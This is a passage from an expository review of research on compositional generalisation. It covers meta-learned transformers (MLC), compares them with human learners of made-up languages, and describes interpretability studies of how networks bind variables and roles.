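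The researchers trained on 82,908 episodes and held back 8,546 for the test. They split the episodes by the transformations in the query. For example, a network might train on moving, rotating and reflecting the same object, then be tested on a combination of moving, rotating and extending. The network was a transformer like Lake and Baroni's, but with 5.7 million weights, about four times as many. It received each grid as a sequence of 25 small squares and, as in MLC, was also trained to copy the study examples.

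For comparison, the researchers tested three general-purpose language models of the time and two models that other developers had trained specially on ARC puzzles. In an easier version of the task, the three study examples all used the same three-step combination as the query. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

| Model | Same combination in the study examples | New three-step combination |
|---|---|---|
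| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-ReARC | 85.85% | 0.87% |
| the same, with training on the study examples | not run | 73.70% |
| Mistral-NeMO-Minitron-8B-Full | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| the same, with training on the study examples | not run | 78.20% |
| MLC, 5.7 million weights | 99.92% | 78.26% |

Much stronger language models have since replaced the three general-purpose ones, so their scores reflect only early 2025. The comparison was also uneven, because the small network had trained on tens of thousands of puzzles of exactly this type and the general-purpose models had not. The two ARC models are a more informative comparison. They failed almost completely when they could use the study examples only as input, as MLC does. When they could also adjust their weights on the study examples of the test episodes,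 much as a MAML network does, the larger one, with 8 billion weights, matched MLC.

MLC's score of 78.26 per cent comes from one division of the episodes. Its average over four different divisions was 86.73 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 points. On a harder set, with more directions of movement, ways of extending and colours, the network reached 88.10 per cent. All the grids were the same size, though, and it is unclear how well the method would handle more complex transformations. When the network made a mistake, it usually drew an object of the wrong shape. It seldom applied only one or two of the three transformations, a common mistake among the other models.

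The researchers then removed parts of the procedure one at a time. Without the copying task, average accuracy fell from 86.73 to 69.05 per cent. Without the study examples of single transformations it fell to 75.27 per cent, so the network could work out much of what it needed from the pairs. Without the study examples of pairs it fell to 21.01 per cent, and the results varied widely between the four divisions. The researchers suggest that going straight from single transformations to a combination of three is much harder than building on combinations of two. Although the network had practised three-step queries in every training episode, its success on unfamiliar combinations depended heavily on seeing, within the same episode, how the transformations combined in pairs, whereas a person who knows what "skip" and "twice" mean can understand "skip twice" without such intermediate examples.

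## People and trained networks on the same task

For decades, claims about how well people combine rules rested mostly on thought experiments like "skip twice". But English speakers already know "twice", so the phrase is a poor test of how people handle new rules. Lake, Linzen and Baroni therefore taught people the language of made-up words and coloured circles in which "dax fep" means RED RED RED (*Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, 2019). In 2023, Lake and Baroni used the same human answers to evaluate MLC.

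### Seven words from fourteen examples

Thirty people did the experiment online, taking 23 minutes on average. Each of the first three stages taught one function word. Participants saw the four primitives and two strings containing that word, and had to fill in covered outputs, with corrections, before they went on to new strings. In the fourth stage, they saw all 14 study examples together and gave outputs for strings that combined the function words. The study examples stayed on the screen during every test, so forgetting should rarely have caused errors. Participants received no feedback on test answers. A program shuffled the words and colours for each participant. They chose from six colours, although the language used only four, to keep them from finding answers by elimination.

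One primitive, "zup" (YELLOW), appeared only by itself in the study examples but was part of every test string, much like "jump" in SCAN. Recurrent networks trained in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples got at most 2.5 per cent of the test strings right. People gave exactly the right sequence 80.7 per cent of the time, with 84.3 per cent accuracy in the stages with a single function word and 76.0 per cent in the last stage. Random guessing would produce a correct two-circle answer 2.8 per cent of the time, and longer ones far less often.

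One of the hardest test strings was "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", which uses all three function words. "Kiki" swaps the outputs of its two sides, so the answer is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. No study example had more than four circles in its output, but people still got 72.5 per cent right when the correct output was longer than any they had studied.

These figures leave out five people who missed at least two check questions whose answers were visible on the screen. They also leave out 13 per cent of the remaining test answers, because the participant had not passed the quiz for that stage. With no exclusions, accuracy was 72.0 per cent. The exclusions are reasonable for a comparison with a network that always has the study examples in its input, but they mean that the accuracy of 80.7 per cent is for attentive people who had learned the examples.

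### Three human biases

Many wrong answers followed a pattern. In 24.4 per cent of all errors, people translated each word into exactly one circle, as if every word were a primitive. For "zup fep", which means YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW, such an answer would be YELLOW and one other circle. Lake and Baroni call this the one-to-one bias. A second bias, iconic concatenation, is a preference for output in the same order as the words. "Zup kiki dax" means RED YELLOW, but a person with this bias answers YELLOW RED. Such answers made up 23.3 per cent of the errors on strings with "kiki".

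The third bias, mutual exclusivity, is the assumption that different words have different meanings. Someone who has learned that "dax" means RED will guess that "zup" means some other colour. Psychologists have long observed this bias in children, who usually take an unfamiliar word to refer to an unfamiliar object.

Lake and Baroni also tested for these biases without giving examples. They asked 29 other people to guess the outputs for seven strings made from five unknown words, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif". Participants answered all seven on one page and could revise their answers to keep them consistent. Eighteen of the 29 followed the one-to-one bias, 23 kept the order of the words, 27 gave every string a different output, and 17 did all three.

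How strongly people apply these biases depends on the context. In a further experiment with 22 people, each question came with its own few examples. When "dax" was RED and the only other colour available was BLUE, 18 of the 22 followed mutual exclusivity and chose a single BLUE circle for "zup". The bias weakened when the examples contradicted it or when more colours were available, and 68.2 per cent of answers followed it across all such questions. Lake and Baroni suspect that when five unnamed colours are available, people conclude that the experimenter can't expect them to rely on the bias. When every colour already belonged to another word, answers split evenly between reusing a colour and giving the new word a longer output.

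These inductive biases can help or hurt. Mutual exclusivity quickly rules out the useless hypothesis that all words mean the same thing, while the one-to-one bias misleads people whenever there is a function word.

### Scoring the models on human answers

A trained network can answer by choosing the most probable symbol at each step or by drawing symbols at random according to their probabilities. With the first method, the best MLC run had a perfect score and the average of ten runs was 92.9 per cent. Because people do not all answer alike, Lake and Baroni used the second method to compare the best run with a group of people. The sampled answers were correct 82.4 per cent of the time, close to the human 80.7 per cent. MLC's accuracy on each of the ten test strings also correlated with people's (r = 0.79), so the same strings tended to be hard for both.

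Matching average accuracy is a weak test, because two learners can be right equally often and make different mistakes. Lake and Baroni therefore also compared models by log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gave to the answers people actually produced:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid S, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a test string, $y_i$ is one person's answer to it and $S$ again stands for the study examples. The sum is always negative, and a score closer to zero is better. Since a single answer with zero probability would ruin a model's score, Lake and Baroni mixed some random guessing into every model:

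$$P(s) = (1-\lambda)\,P_M(s) + \frac{\lambda}{7}$$

$P_M(s)$ is the model's own probability for symbol $s$. The seven possible symbols are the six colours and a marker that ends the answer. The share of guessing, $\lambda$, was fitted separately for each model.

| Model | Few-shot task | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| MLC trained only to copy study examples | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
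| Ordinary transformer | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| Symbolic model with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| MLC trained only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Symbolic model with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained for both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

Uniform guessing gives every symbol a probability of one in seven, so its score implies that people chose about 990 symbols in the few-shot task. For that many choices, MLC's score means that it gave the symbol a person chose an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.70, compared with about 0.58 for the symbolic model with random slips.

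That symbolic model starts with the correct grammar and treats every human mistake as an accident. It predicts people's responses fairly well, which supports the view that most of them had found the rules. Adding the one-to-one bias and a tendency to mix up a function's arguments improves its score by 181.6 points and brings it within 0.9 points of MLC. Lake and Baroni count one model as better on this task only if the gap is at least 8 points. The near tie is unsurprising, because the biased symbolic model produces its errors with the same procedure that generated the errors in MLC's training. MLC's task was harder in one respect, because it had to infer the grammar from the examples instead of starting with it.

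MLC leads the symbolic model by 315.4 points on the open-ended task, where Lake and Baroni required a gap of at least 57. They trained MLC on the answers of 23 or 24 participants and had it predict the answers of the others, repeating until every participant had been held out once. The symbolic model contained the three biases and could not learn anything else from the other participants. The lead therefore reflects what MLC learned from human data, such as answers that follow the biases only in part. When trained only on correct answers to generated grammars, the same network did worse than the symbolic model. One participant used a separate colour for every letter of a word, which no version of MLC could represent because each word enters the network as a single unit.

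### How far the comparison goes

Human-style mistakes made up a fifth of MLC's training, a share Lake and Baroni chose to match the rate of human errors on the task they were modelling. Half of these mistakes were one-to-one translations, and the other half came from applying the rules with a chance of swapping a function's two arguments. MLC's sampled accuracy of 82.4 per cent and the existence of its human-like errors are therefore largely products of its training. The mix of errors still differed from people's. One-to-one translations made up 56.3 per cent of MLC's errors, more than twice the human share, and only 13.8 per cent of its errors on strings with "kiki" kept the order of the words.

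The version trained only on correct answers is better evidence that practice on many grammars produces human-like behaviour. Its training included no human mistakes, yet it predicted people's responses 41.9 points better than the symbolic model with random slips.

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, replaced the artificial mistakes with real ones. They trained a larger transformer, with about 30 million weights, on the correct answers from MLC's 100,000 episodes, then on the answers of 166 people who had each learned one of eight other grammars. On the original participants and their grammar, the network scored −343.6, slightly better than the best MLC model. It scored −466.4 when trained only on generated grammars and −1,653.6 when trained only on human answers. The network therefore needed both kinds of data,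 but nobody had to write the biases into its training. Its errors still didn't fully match people's. One-to-one translations made up 44.4 per cent of them, and only 7.0 per cent of its errors on strings with "kiki" kept the order of the words.

The new data cover eight grammars, whereas the 2023 comparison used only one, with three function words. But all eight came from MLC's meta-grammar, and the researchers chose ones on which every network trained only on correct answers had scored 100 per cent. It is therefore still unknown how people and networks compare on grammars that are hard for networks. There are also no human results yet for rules outside the meta-grammar, like those in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*.

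In the experiment on mutual exclusivity, people's answers followed the bias 68.2 per cent of the time. The answers of the MLC model trained for both tasks followed it 98.0 per cent of the time, regardless of the examples and available colours. The test was unfair to the network, which could not take the available colours into account; the researchers only blocked it from using the missing ones. After training on these participants' answers, with the available colours in its input, the network followed the bias 68.6 per cent of the time, but it was reproducing data it had already seen.

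Unlike the trained network, the participants had not practised on thousands of artificial grammars, though they brought a lifetime of language and schooling. Lake and Baroni present MLC as a model of adult skill and say that its training is not a realistic account of how children acquire that skill. They do think practice could play a part, because children become better at combining functions between infancy and preschool age.

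### When one rule changes what another can do

In the coloured-circle language, a function word applies to its arguments whatever the other words do. Many real operations, however, affect what can be done next. Peeling an orange makes it possible to divide it into segments, while juicing it first makes that impossible. *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (Zhou, Lake and Williams, 2024) tested such cases with cartoon cars. Each participant learned three functions, presented as machines in a factory. One might add an oval window to a car without one, and another might paint any window green. In that order, the car leaves with a green window. In the reverse order, the car has no window when it reaches the painting machine, so the window added afterwards stays unpainted.

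The 117 participants had seen nine cars go through each machine, but had never seen a car go through two machines in a row. They produced the right car 86.8 per cent of the time. Accuracy was nearly the same, between 85.8 and 88.8 per cent, whether one machine enabled the other, blocked it, or came too late to do either. The experiment found no sign that some of these orders are harder to learn than others, as linguists had proposed. Most mistakes were applying only one of the machines or applying them in the wrong order.

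Zhou and colleagues trained MLC on 50,000 episodes with other functions of the same kind. It got 97.9 per cent of generated problems right. On half of the function sets from the human experiment, held out for testing, it got 81.9 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for people. They then trained it further on human answers to the other half and on artificial episodes in which the order of the functions was sometimes reversed. Its accuracy rose to 88.6 per cent, and it predicted individual human answers better. People were equally good at all four kinds of interaction, but the network took longest to learn the one in which the first function makes the second possible.

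The human scores in these experiments come from tasks with a few clearly separated functions, and people do worse with some other rules. In an older experiment that Lake, Jagadish and Jiang reanalysed, people learned rules such as "the largest blue object in the set" from labelled examples. Across 108 rules, they were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for always answering "no". Some accepted blue objects that were not the largest, as if they had learned a simpler rule.

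### The order of the examples

Lake and Baroni's participants learned one function word at a time, while MLC received its study examples in random order. The order of examples matters for people. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022), participants learned where to drag a pirate on a screen in response to a coloured shape. In one version, the colour determined the horizontal position and the shape determined the vertical position. Participants trained on nine of the 25 combinations of five colours and five shapes, then had to place the pirate for the other 16 without feedback.

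In one comparison, Dekker and colleagues trained everyone on one row and one column of the grid, which together contain every colour and every shape. When the row and the column came one after the other, 47 of 58 people generalised to the new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 when the same nine examples came in mixed order. In an earlier comparison of different training examples, 47 of 64 people generalised after training on a row and a column, but only 21 of 61 did after training on the two diagonals, where colour and shape change together. With positions arranged in rings and spokes instead of a grid, the differences were in the same direction but smaller. All these counts exclude people who did not learn the training examples.

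Ordinary networks learned the nine training positions and mostly failed on the rest. When training orders were compared on the grid, 1 of 58 networks generalised after separate blocks and none of 60 after mixed training. Many functions fit nine positions, and nothing in the training favours the one that treats colour and shape separately. Dekker and colleagues got much closer to the human pattern by adding a second set of weights, which opened a connection only when an input and an output tended to change together from one example to the next. For example, if the pirate moves sideways when the colour changes and the shape stays the same, the connection between colour and horizontal position opens. This gives the network a built-in preference for learning one variable at a time.

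Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, obtained a similar effect through meta-learning. They trained a transformer on many tasks of this kind, froze its weights, and gave it nine examples of a new task as input. It placed the new combinations well and did better when the examples came in blocks. A network that learned the task by changing its weights did better with mixed examples, because blocks led to catastrophic forgetting, but it still did poorly on new combinations. Further experiments confirmed that the transformer did better with blocks because the meta-learning had used blocked examples. However, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which had no such special training, also did better with blocks, which makes the use of blocked examples in meta-learning a less complete explanation.

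When Russin and colleagues rotated the grid, so that neither colour nor shape alone determined a coordinate, the network failed to learn from its input. Its errors then drove larger changes to its weights, and it now learned better from mixed examples than from blocks. Dekker and colleagues did not test people on a rotated grid, but people show the same reversal when they learn categories. They do better with blocks if a simple rule separates the categories and with mixed examples if none does. A network that can solve a task from its input also remembers less once the examples are gone, because it makes few errors and its weights barely change. People who can hold a task in working memory likewise learn it faster and retain it less well.

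The order of examples can change which rule people infer. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, participants had to work out how one object's stripes and spots changed a quantity belonging to another object. The rule was to multiply the quantity by the number of stripes, then subtract the number of spots. Participants' answers matched this rule on 44.7 per cent of new cases when the examples built up from the multiplication to the full rule, compared with 22.6 per cent when the order of examples did not build up to it.

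### Rules or the patterns that rules leave behind

A network that performs as well as people on problems generated by rules may have learned the rules or the statistical regularities that the rules produce. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, built a test to tell these apart. In their game, a player uncovers tiles on a 7 by 7 board, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Eight sets of boards followed rules, for example that the red tiles form a rectangle or a symmetrical pattern. For each set, the researchers trained a separate network to guess a hidden tile from the others and used its guesses, tile by tile, to turn random boards into new ones. No rule generated these new boards, but they had nearly the same statistics as the originals, such as how often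 neighbouring tiles matched.

People did better on the boards made by rules. A recurrent network trained by meta-learning did better on the imitations, as did three other designs, including a transformer. In some cases a network trained only on boards made by rules did better on the imitations, which it had never seen, than on new boards made by rules. But people did equally well on symmetrical boards and their imitations, and the recurrent network did better on real rectangles and crosses than on imitations of them.

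Part of the human advantage may come from familiarity with shapes like rectangles, and the network that made the imitations may have filled them with regularities that other networks learn easily. The networks also learned by reinforcement, with rewards for uncovering tiles, so the result does not carry over directly to MLC. But it shows why human-like scores on generated problems don't establish how a network solves them. Lake and Baroni's test includes nothing like the imitation boards, so evidence that MLC applies rules has to come from examining the network or changing the rules it is tested on.

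## How a trained network carries out a rule internally

Researchers can look for evidence of rules inside a network because they can inspect every vector it computes. They usually begin by recording what information a part of the network carries. Information can be present without affecting the answer, so they also intervene. In an ablation, they replace the output of one part with its average over many inputs, which removes anything specific to the current input. In an activation edit, they change the information the part carries and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

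### A circuit for one function word

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) used these methods on a smaller relative of MLC's network, with two encoder and two decoder layers and eight attention heads per layer. They trained it on 10,000 episodes, and it answered 94 per cent of 2,000 new ones correctly. The new episodes could reuse primitives and functions from training, but never in the same combination. An earlier version, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025), reported 98 per cent.

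One of their examples has the study examples A → RED, B → BLUE, D → PINK and "B S D" → PINK BLUE PINK. The letter S is a function word, and its single example shows that it puts the output of its right-hand argument on both sides of the output of its left-hand one. The query is "A S B", so the correct answer is BLUE RED BLUE. The network reaches it in five steps:

1. In the first encoder layer, each symbol in the study examples attends to its copy in the query and picks up the copy's position. A now carries the label "first in the query" and B the label "third in the query".
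2. In the second encoder layer, each colour attends to its own symbol and picks up that label. RED now carries "first in the query" and BLUE "third in the query".
3. Other heads in the same layer work on the example of the function. Each PINK in PINK BLUE PINK attends to D, and BLUE attends to B. One head supplies the position of the argument and another the position of S, and the difference between the two shows on which side of S the argument stands. PINK therefore carries "third in the example" and BLUE "first in the example".
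4. The decoder begins with a start marker, which attends to the first colour in the example's output. This is PINK, so the marker picks up the label "third".
5. The output head, in the last decoder layer, attends to the colour whose position in the query matches this label. The colour is BLUE, and the head copies it into the answer.

The decoder then repeats the last two steps. The second colour in the example's output is BLUE, labelled "first", so the decoder outputs RED. The third is PINK again, so it outputs BLUE. The network has turned the example of S into a pattern of positions (third, first, third) and filled it with the query's symbols. BLUE has two labels, because B is third in the query but first in the example, and the circuit keeps the two separate.

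Tang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer. The output head contributed more than any other decoder head to the score of the correct colour, and for the first three colours of an answer it attended to the right one more than 90 per cent of the time. They then looked for the encoder heads that supplied the labels from the query by ablating all the encoder heads but one and checking whether the output head still attended to the right colour. This identified the heads in steps 1 and 2. The method fails for step 3, where two heads each supply half of the information, so there they ablated one head at a time.

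They then checked that each step depends on the one before. When they ablated the head in step 1 and another that does the same job, the query positions disappeared from the vectors of step 2. Ablating either head in step 3 disrupted the labels that the decoder picks up in step 4. Ablating the head in step 4 and two similar ones removed those labels from the output head.

In the strongest test, Tang and colleagues edited the network's activations, swapping the positions that A and B pick up in step 1 and leaving the labels from the function's example unchanged. The output head then attended to RED wherever it had attended to BLUE, as it should if the account is right. Shuffling the positions at random had no such effect. But the answers changed much less than the attention did. Accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent, so the network still gave the original answer in most cases. Several heads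 perform each step, and removing any single one makes little difference, so the circuit is one of several overlapping routes to the answer.

Tang and colleagues also looked for a vector that represents the function itself by training simple classifiers to identify the function from the network's activity at every position. The classifiers did no better than chance. The network apparently reads the pattern from the example each time instead of representing S as an operation. This is why the same heads work for any function that rearranges and repeats its arguments, including one that never occurred in training.

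This generality is limited. Every query in the experiment applies one function once, whereas Lake and Baroni's participants had to interpret strings with up to three function words. Tang and colleagues expect several or nested functions to need a more complex circuit. The circuit also depends on the function word being in second place, as it always was in training. When they put the function word first ("S A B"), accuracy dropped to chance. However, they found nearly the same circuit in a second network with three layers on each side and half as many heads per layer. This network was trained on functions with up to five arguments and got 96.0 per cent right.

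### One adder for numbers and variables

The heads in this circuit move and copy symbols but compute nothing new. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studied a task that combines lookup with addition. For example, given "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", the network should answer 36. Sums wrap around at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Queries add two numbers, two variables, or one of each. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single feed-forward block, a group of units that processes each position separately.

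Exoo and colleagues removed about 30 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from the training data in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, "c + 3" was missing too whenever c was 1. They also kept certain variables off one side of the plus sign, so the network might see "14 + b" but never "b + 14". After training, it got 99.4 per cent of the missing sums right, and 99.6 per cent of the queries with a variable in a new position.

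In the first layer, each number in the list of assignments attends to the variable just before it, so that 17 carries the label b. The equals sign, where the answer appears, attends to the two items on either side of the plus sign. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to any number whose label matches one of those items, and so retrieves 17. It retrieves a plain number such as 19 directly. The feed-forward block then adds the two numbers.

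Two checks suggest that one adder serves both kinds of query. The vector that reaches the block is nearly the same whether a sum is written in variables or in plain numbers, while different sums produce dissimilar vectors. Exoo and colleagues also ran the block by itself, without the lookup, on every pair of numbers, and it got 99.94 per cent right.

The high score on the missing sums shows that the block learned addition rather than a list of sums. It is weaker evidence for reuse, because those sums were missing in both forms. The evidence for reuse comes from the matching vectors and from the variables in new positions. The design also encouraged reuse, since every sum had to pass through the network's only feed-forward block, but the block could still have used separate units for variables and plain numbers, and it did not. Some researchers build separate reusable modules into a network,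 but here ordinary training produced the division between lookup and addition.

The parts developed at different times. The network could add plain numbers after about 5,000 training steps. Its accuracy on variables rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, when the lookup formed, but it learned to handle variables in new positions only between steps 14,500 and 16,000. Until then, the equals sign attended too weakly to one variable when that variable appeared in a position it had not occupied in training. For about 9,000 steps, the network had a working adder and a working lookup but still failed on some new combinations, because the connection between them did not yet cover every case. A second training run showed the same delay with a different variable. Reuse also depended on the training data. The network needed at least a quarter of all number pairs to learn the rest, and about one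 query with two variables for every five with none.

### Variables in a large language model

Researchers trained both of these networks on a task designed for the experiment. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for comparable parts in Llama3-70B, a general-purpose language model from Meta. They gave it sequences that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. After "cup tree cup" and "moon dog moon", for example, "hat road" should continue with "hat". After "cup tree tree" and "moon dog dog", it should continue with "road". Psychologists have used patterns of this kind to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so only the pattern could help the model predict the answer, and it got 95 per cent right.

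"Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models" describes three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the last word of each example with the two before it and output a variable, A if it repeats the first word and B if it repeats the second. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, attend to the variables at the ends of the examples and predict which variable comes next. Retrieval heads, in the late layers, then find the word that has this variable in the unfinished example and output it.

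To separate the variable from the word, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which an example ends with the same word in different roles. "Cup" is A in "cup tree cup" but B in "tree cup cup". They copied the output of single heads from one prompt into the other, and for a small set of heads this pushed the model towards the answer that fits the other rule. Separately, they ablated the heads with the strongest effects one after another, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to ablate nearly all the other heads in the same layers to get this result. These tests used only 20 prompts each, but their results agree with the model's attention patterns, which Yang and colleagues measured on more than a thousand prompts per rule.

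The variables are only approximately abstract. The first two groups of heads produce similar vectors mainly when the variable is the same, but these vectors also retain some information about the word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same.

The language model also seems to differ from the small network that Tang and colleagues studied, in that it stores a description of the rule rather than copying a pattern from an example. Its symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that other researchers had found to produce function vectors, which summarise the task that a set of examples illustrates. Tang and colleagues found no such summary in their network. Both networks can apply a rule to words that have never occurred together because they represent the rule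 separately from the words.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on two patterns, ABA and ABB, to investigate where symbolic mechanisms come from. To measure how much a network relies on variables, they edited its activations at the last word of the example, where the two patterns first differ. The edit subtracts the average vector for one rule and adds the average vector for the other. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires.

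The flip rate was 0 per cent with 50 different words in training, 5 per cent with 100, and close to 100 per cent with 500 or more. Increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the rate for 100 words from 5 to 95 per cent. The network with 100 words and two rules already answered new problems correctly, so correct answers did not guarantee that it used variables. With much longer training, the flip rate of such networks also rose. The network's design mattered far less. A feed-forward network without attention had a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, although it took about twice as long to train as a transformer.

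This fits the finding that transformers pass the add-jump test once SCAN contains more verbs. It does not explain everything Yang and colleagues saw, because Li and Webb's transformers developed only the symbol abstraction heads. They applied the rule by a different method, rotating the vectors for the query's two words so that the correct one reached the output.

### Tensor products: binding a word to its role

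In each of these cases the network has to record which item occupies which place. Adding up the vectors for the words would not work, because "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" would give the same sum. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out a general solution, the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each bound to a role, such as subject or object. Every filler has a vector $f$ and every role a vector $r$. Binding multiplies each number in $f$ by each number in $r$, which gives a table, $f \otimes r$. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

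$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Suppose that John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences and can be left out. For "John saw Mary", the tables for John as subject and Mary as object add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3 & -3\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ 3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

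For "Mary saw John", the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 3\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & -2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 3 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different representations, and the words can be recovered from them. You can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row of its table by the subject vector entry by entry, adding up the results and dividing by 2, the squared length of that vector. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), which is John. The same procedure with the object vector gives (3, 1), which is Mary. This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. When role vectors are not at right angles, a slightly different calculation still recovers the words exactly, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

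A code with separate vectors for words and roles has the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, because the vectors that represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". A code with one vector for each word-role pair, such as "John as subject", would not guarantee this.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks develop codes of this form without being designed to. A network's vectors are long lists of numbers with no visible pattern, so the researchers allowed for a transformation, $WT + b$, which stretches, rotates and shifts the table but preserves its structure. They fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that the formula matched the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Then they replaced the network's vectors with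 the formula's and checked whether the rest of the network still produced correct answers. They had to choose the set of roles themselves.

They first trained networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position from both ends of the list, the networks answered correctly from the formula's vectors more than 99 per cent of the time in eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3 per cent of the time in the other. When every letter had the same role, the networks did poorly.

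They then applied the method to GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three grammatical tasks. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the input with vectors computed from the formula. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on all six tasks, as long as the roles were specific to the task (for example, "adjective describing the object") and each word's vector also carried information about the words before it.

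Because the representation is a sum of terms, the researchers could also edit a single term. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the term for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the term for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the predicted answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign that the model's code is only approximately symbolic.

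The network could still be storing each pair separately, since a fitted formula can imitate that. The researchers therefore left some pairs out of the fitting, such as the letter C in third place, and tested the formula on lists that contained them. If the network had stored pairs separately, the formula could only have guessed where the left-out letters belonged, and with three of them a guess is right one time in six. The formula did much better than that in every case except the standard transformer on interleaving and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

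The networks had been trained on these pairs, which were left out only when fitting the formula. The test therefore shows that a network encodes the pairs it was trained on regularly enough for an outside observer to predict the code for a pair, but not that the network could handle a pair missing from its training data.

### Why a regular code can fail on new combinations

In COGS, a transformer trained on sentences where "hedgehog" is only ever a subject often fails when it appears as an object. That seems odd if networks bind words to roles in a regular way. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop regular codes only for the combinations that occurred in its training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that stores one vector per word in a table. In a well-known result, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close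 to "queen". Nothing in the table links these entries, and the regularity arises only because training moves each vector to a suitable place. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would never have moved there. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in a transformer, which is not a lookup table.

Li and Webb came close to testing this. In some of their training sets, half of the words only ever played A and the other half only played B, just as "hedgehog" is only ever a subject. The networks answered new sequences of this kind almost perfectly. When the two groups of words swapped roles in the test, the networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 failed. Networks trained on a much larger vocabulary handled the swap, although they too had never seen a word change roles. They seem to have learned from the variety of words that any word could fill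 either role.

A network may also contain a better method than its answers reveal. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained one small transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese and another to turn English into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "the pen on the table" were always direct objects. On test sentences such as "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", where the phrase is an indirect object, accuracy was 47.0 per cent for translation and 55.3 per cent for formulas. The researchers then searched for a subnetwork in each trained model by switching off some parts and leaving the rest unchanged. The subnetworks reached 91.4 and 91.2 per cent. When the phrase was a subject, the full models got almost nothing right, and the subnetworks reached 57.0 and 12.4 per cent. The search used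 sentences of the kind being tested, so training alone could not have isolated these subnetworks.

Kumon and Yanaka then erased grammatical information from the activity of the subnetworks for indirect objects. Without information about where phrases begin and end, accuracy fell almost to zero on both tasks, so these subnetworks depend on sentence structure. But the translation subnetwork's accuracy fell less without information about grammatical relations between words. From these and similar tests, they concluded that the subnetworks also use a second method, acquired early in training, that ignores sentence structure.

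## Tests that change the rules, and the dispute over them

The dispute over MLC concerns two questions. The first is whether the trained network behaves systematically, which tests can decide. The second is whether any behaviour, however good, could answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked for an explanation of systematicity. Most of the new evidence bears on the first question and comes from researchers who tested the network on strings and rules that Lake and Baroni had not tried.

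### Where the benchmark score comes from

Lake and Baroni released 200 validation episodes, which they had kept out of training to check its progress. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (November 2026), Hannah Willkomm, Tim Woydt and colleagues trained the same transformer from scratch. It answered 95.2 per cent of the 2,000 new queries in these episodes correctly, and a version of Lake's 2019 memory network answered 87.8 per cent correctly.

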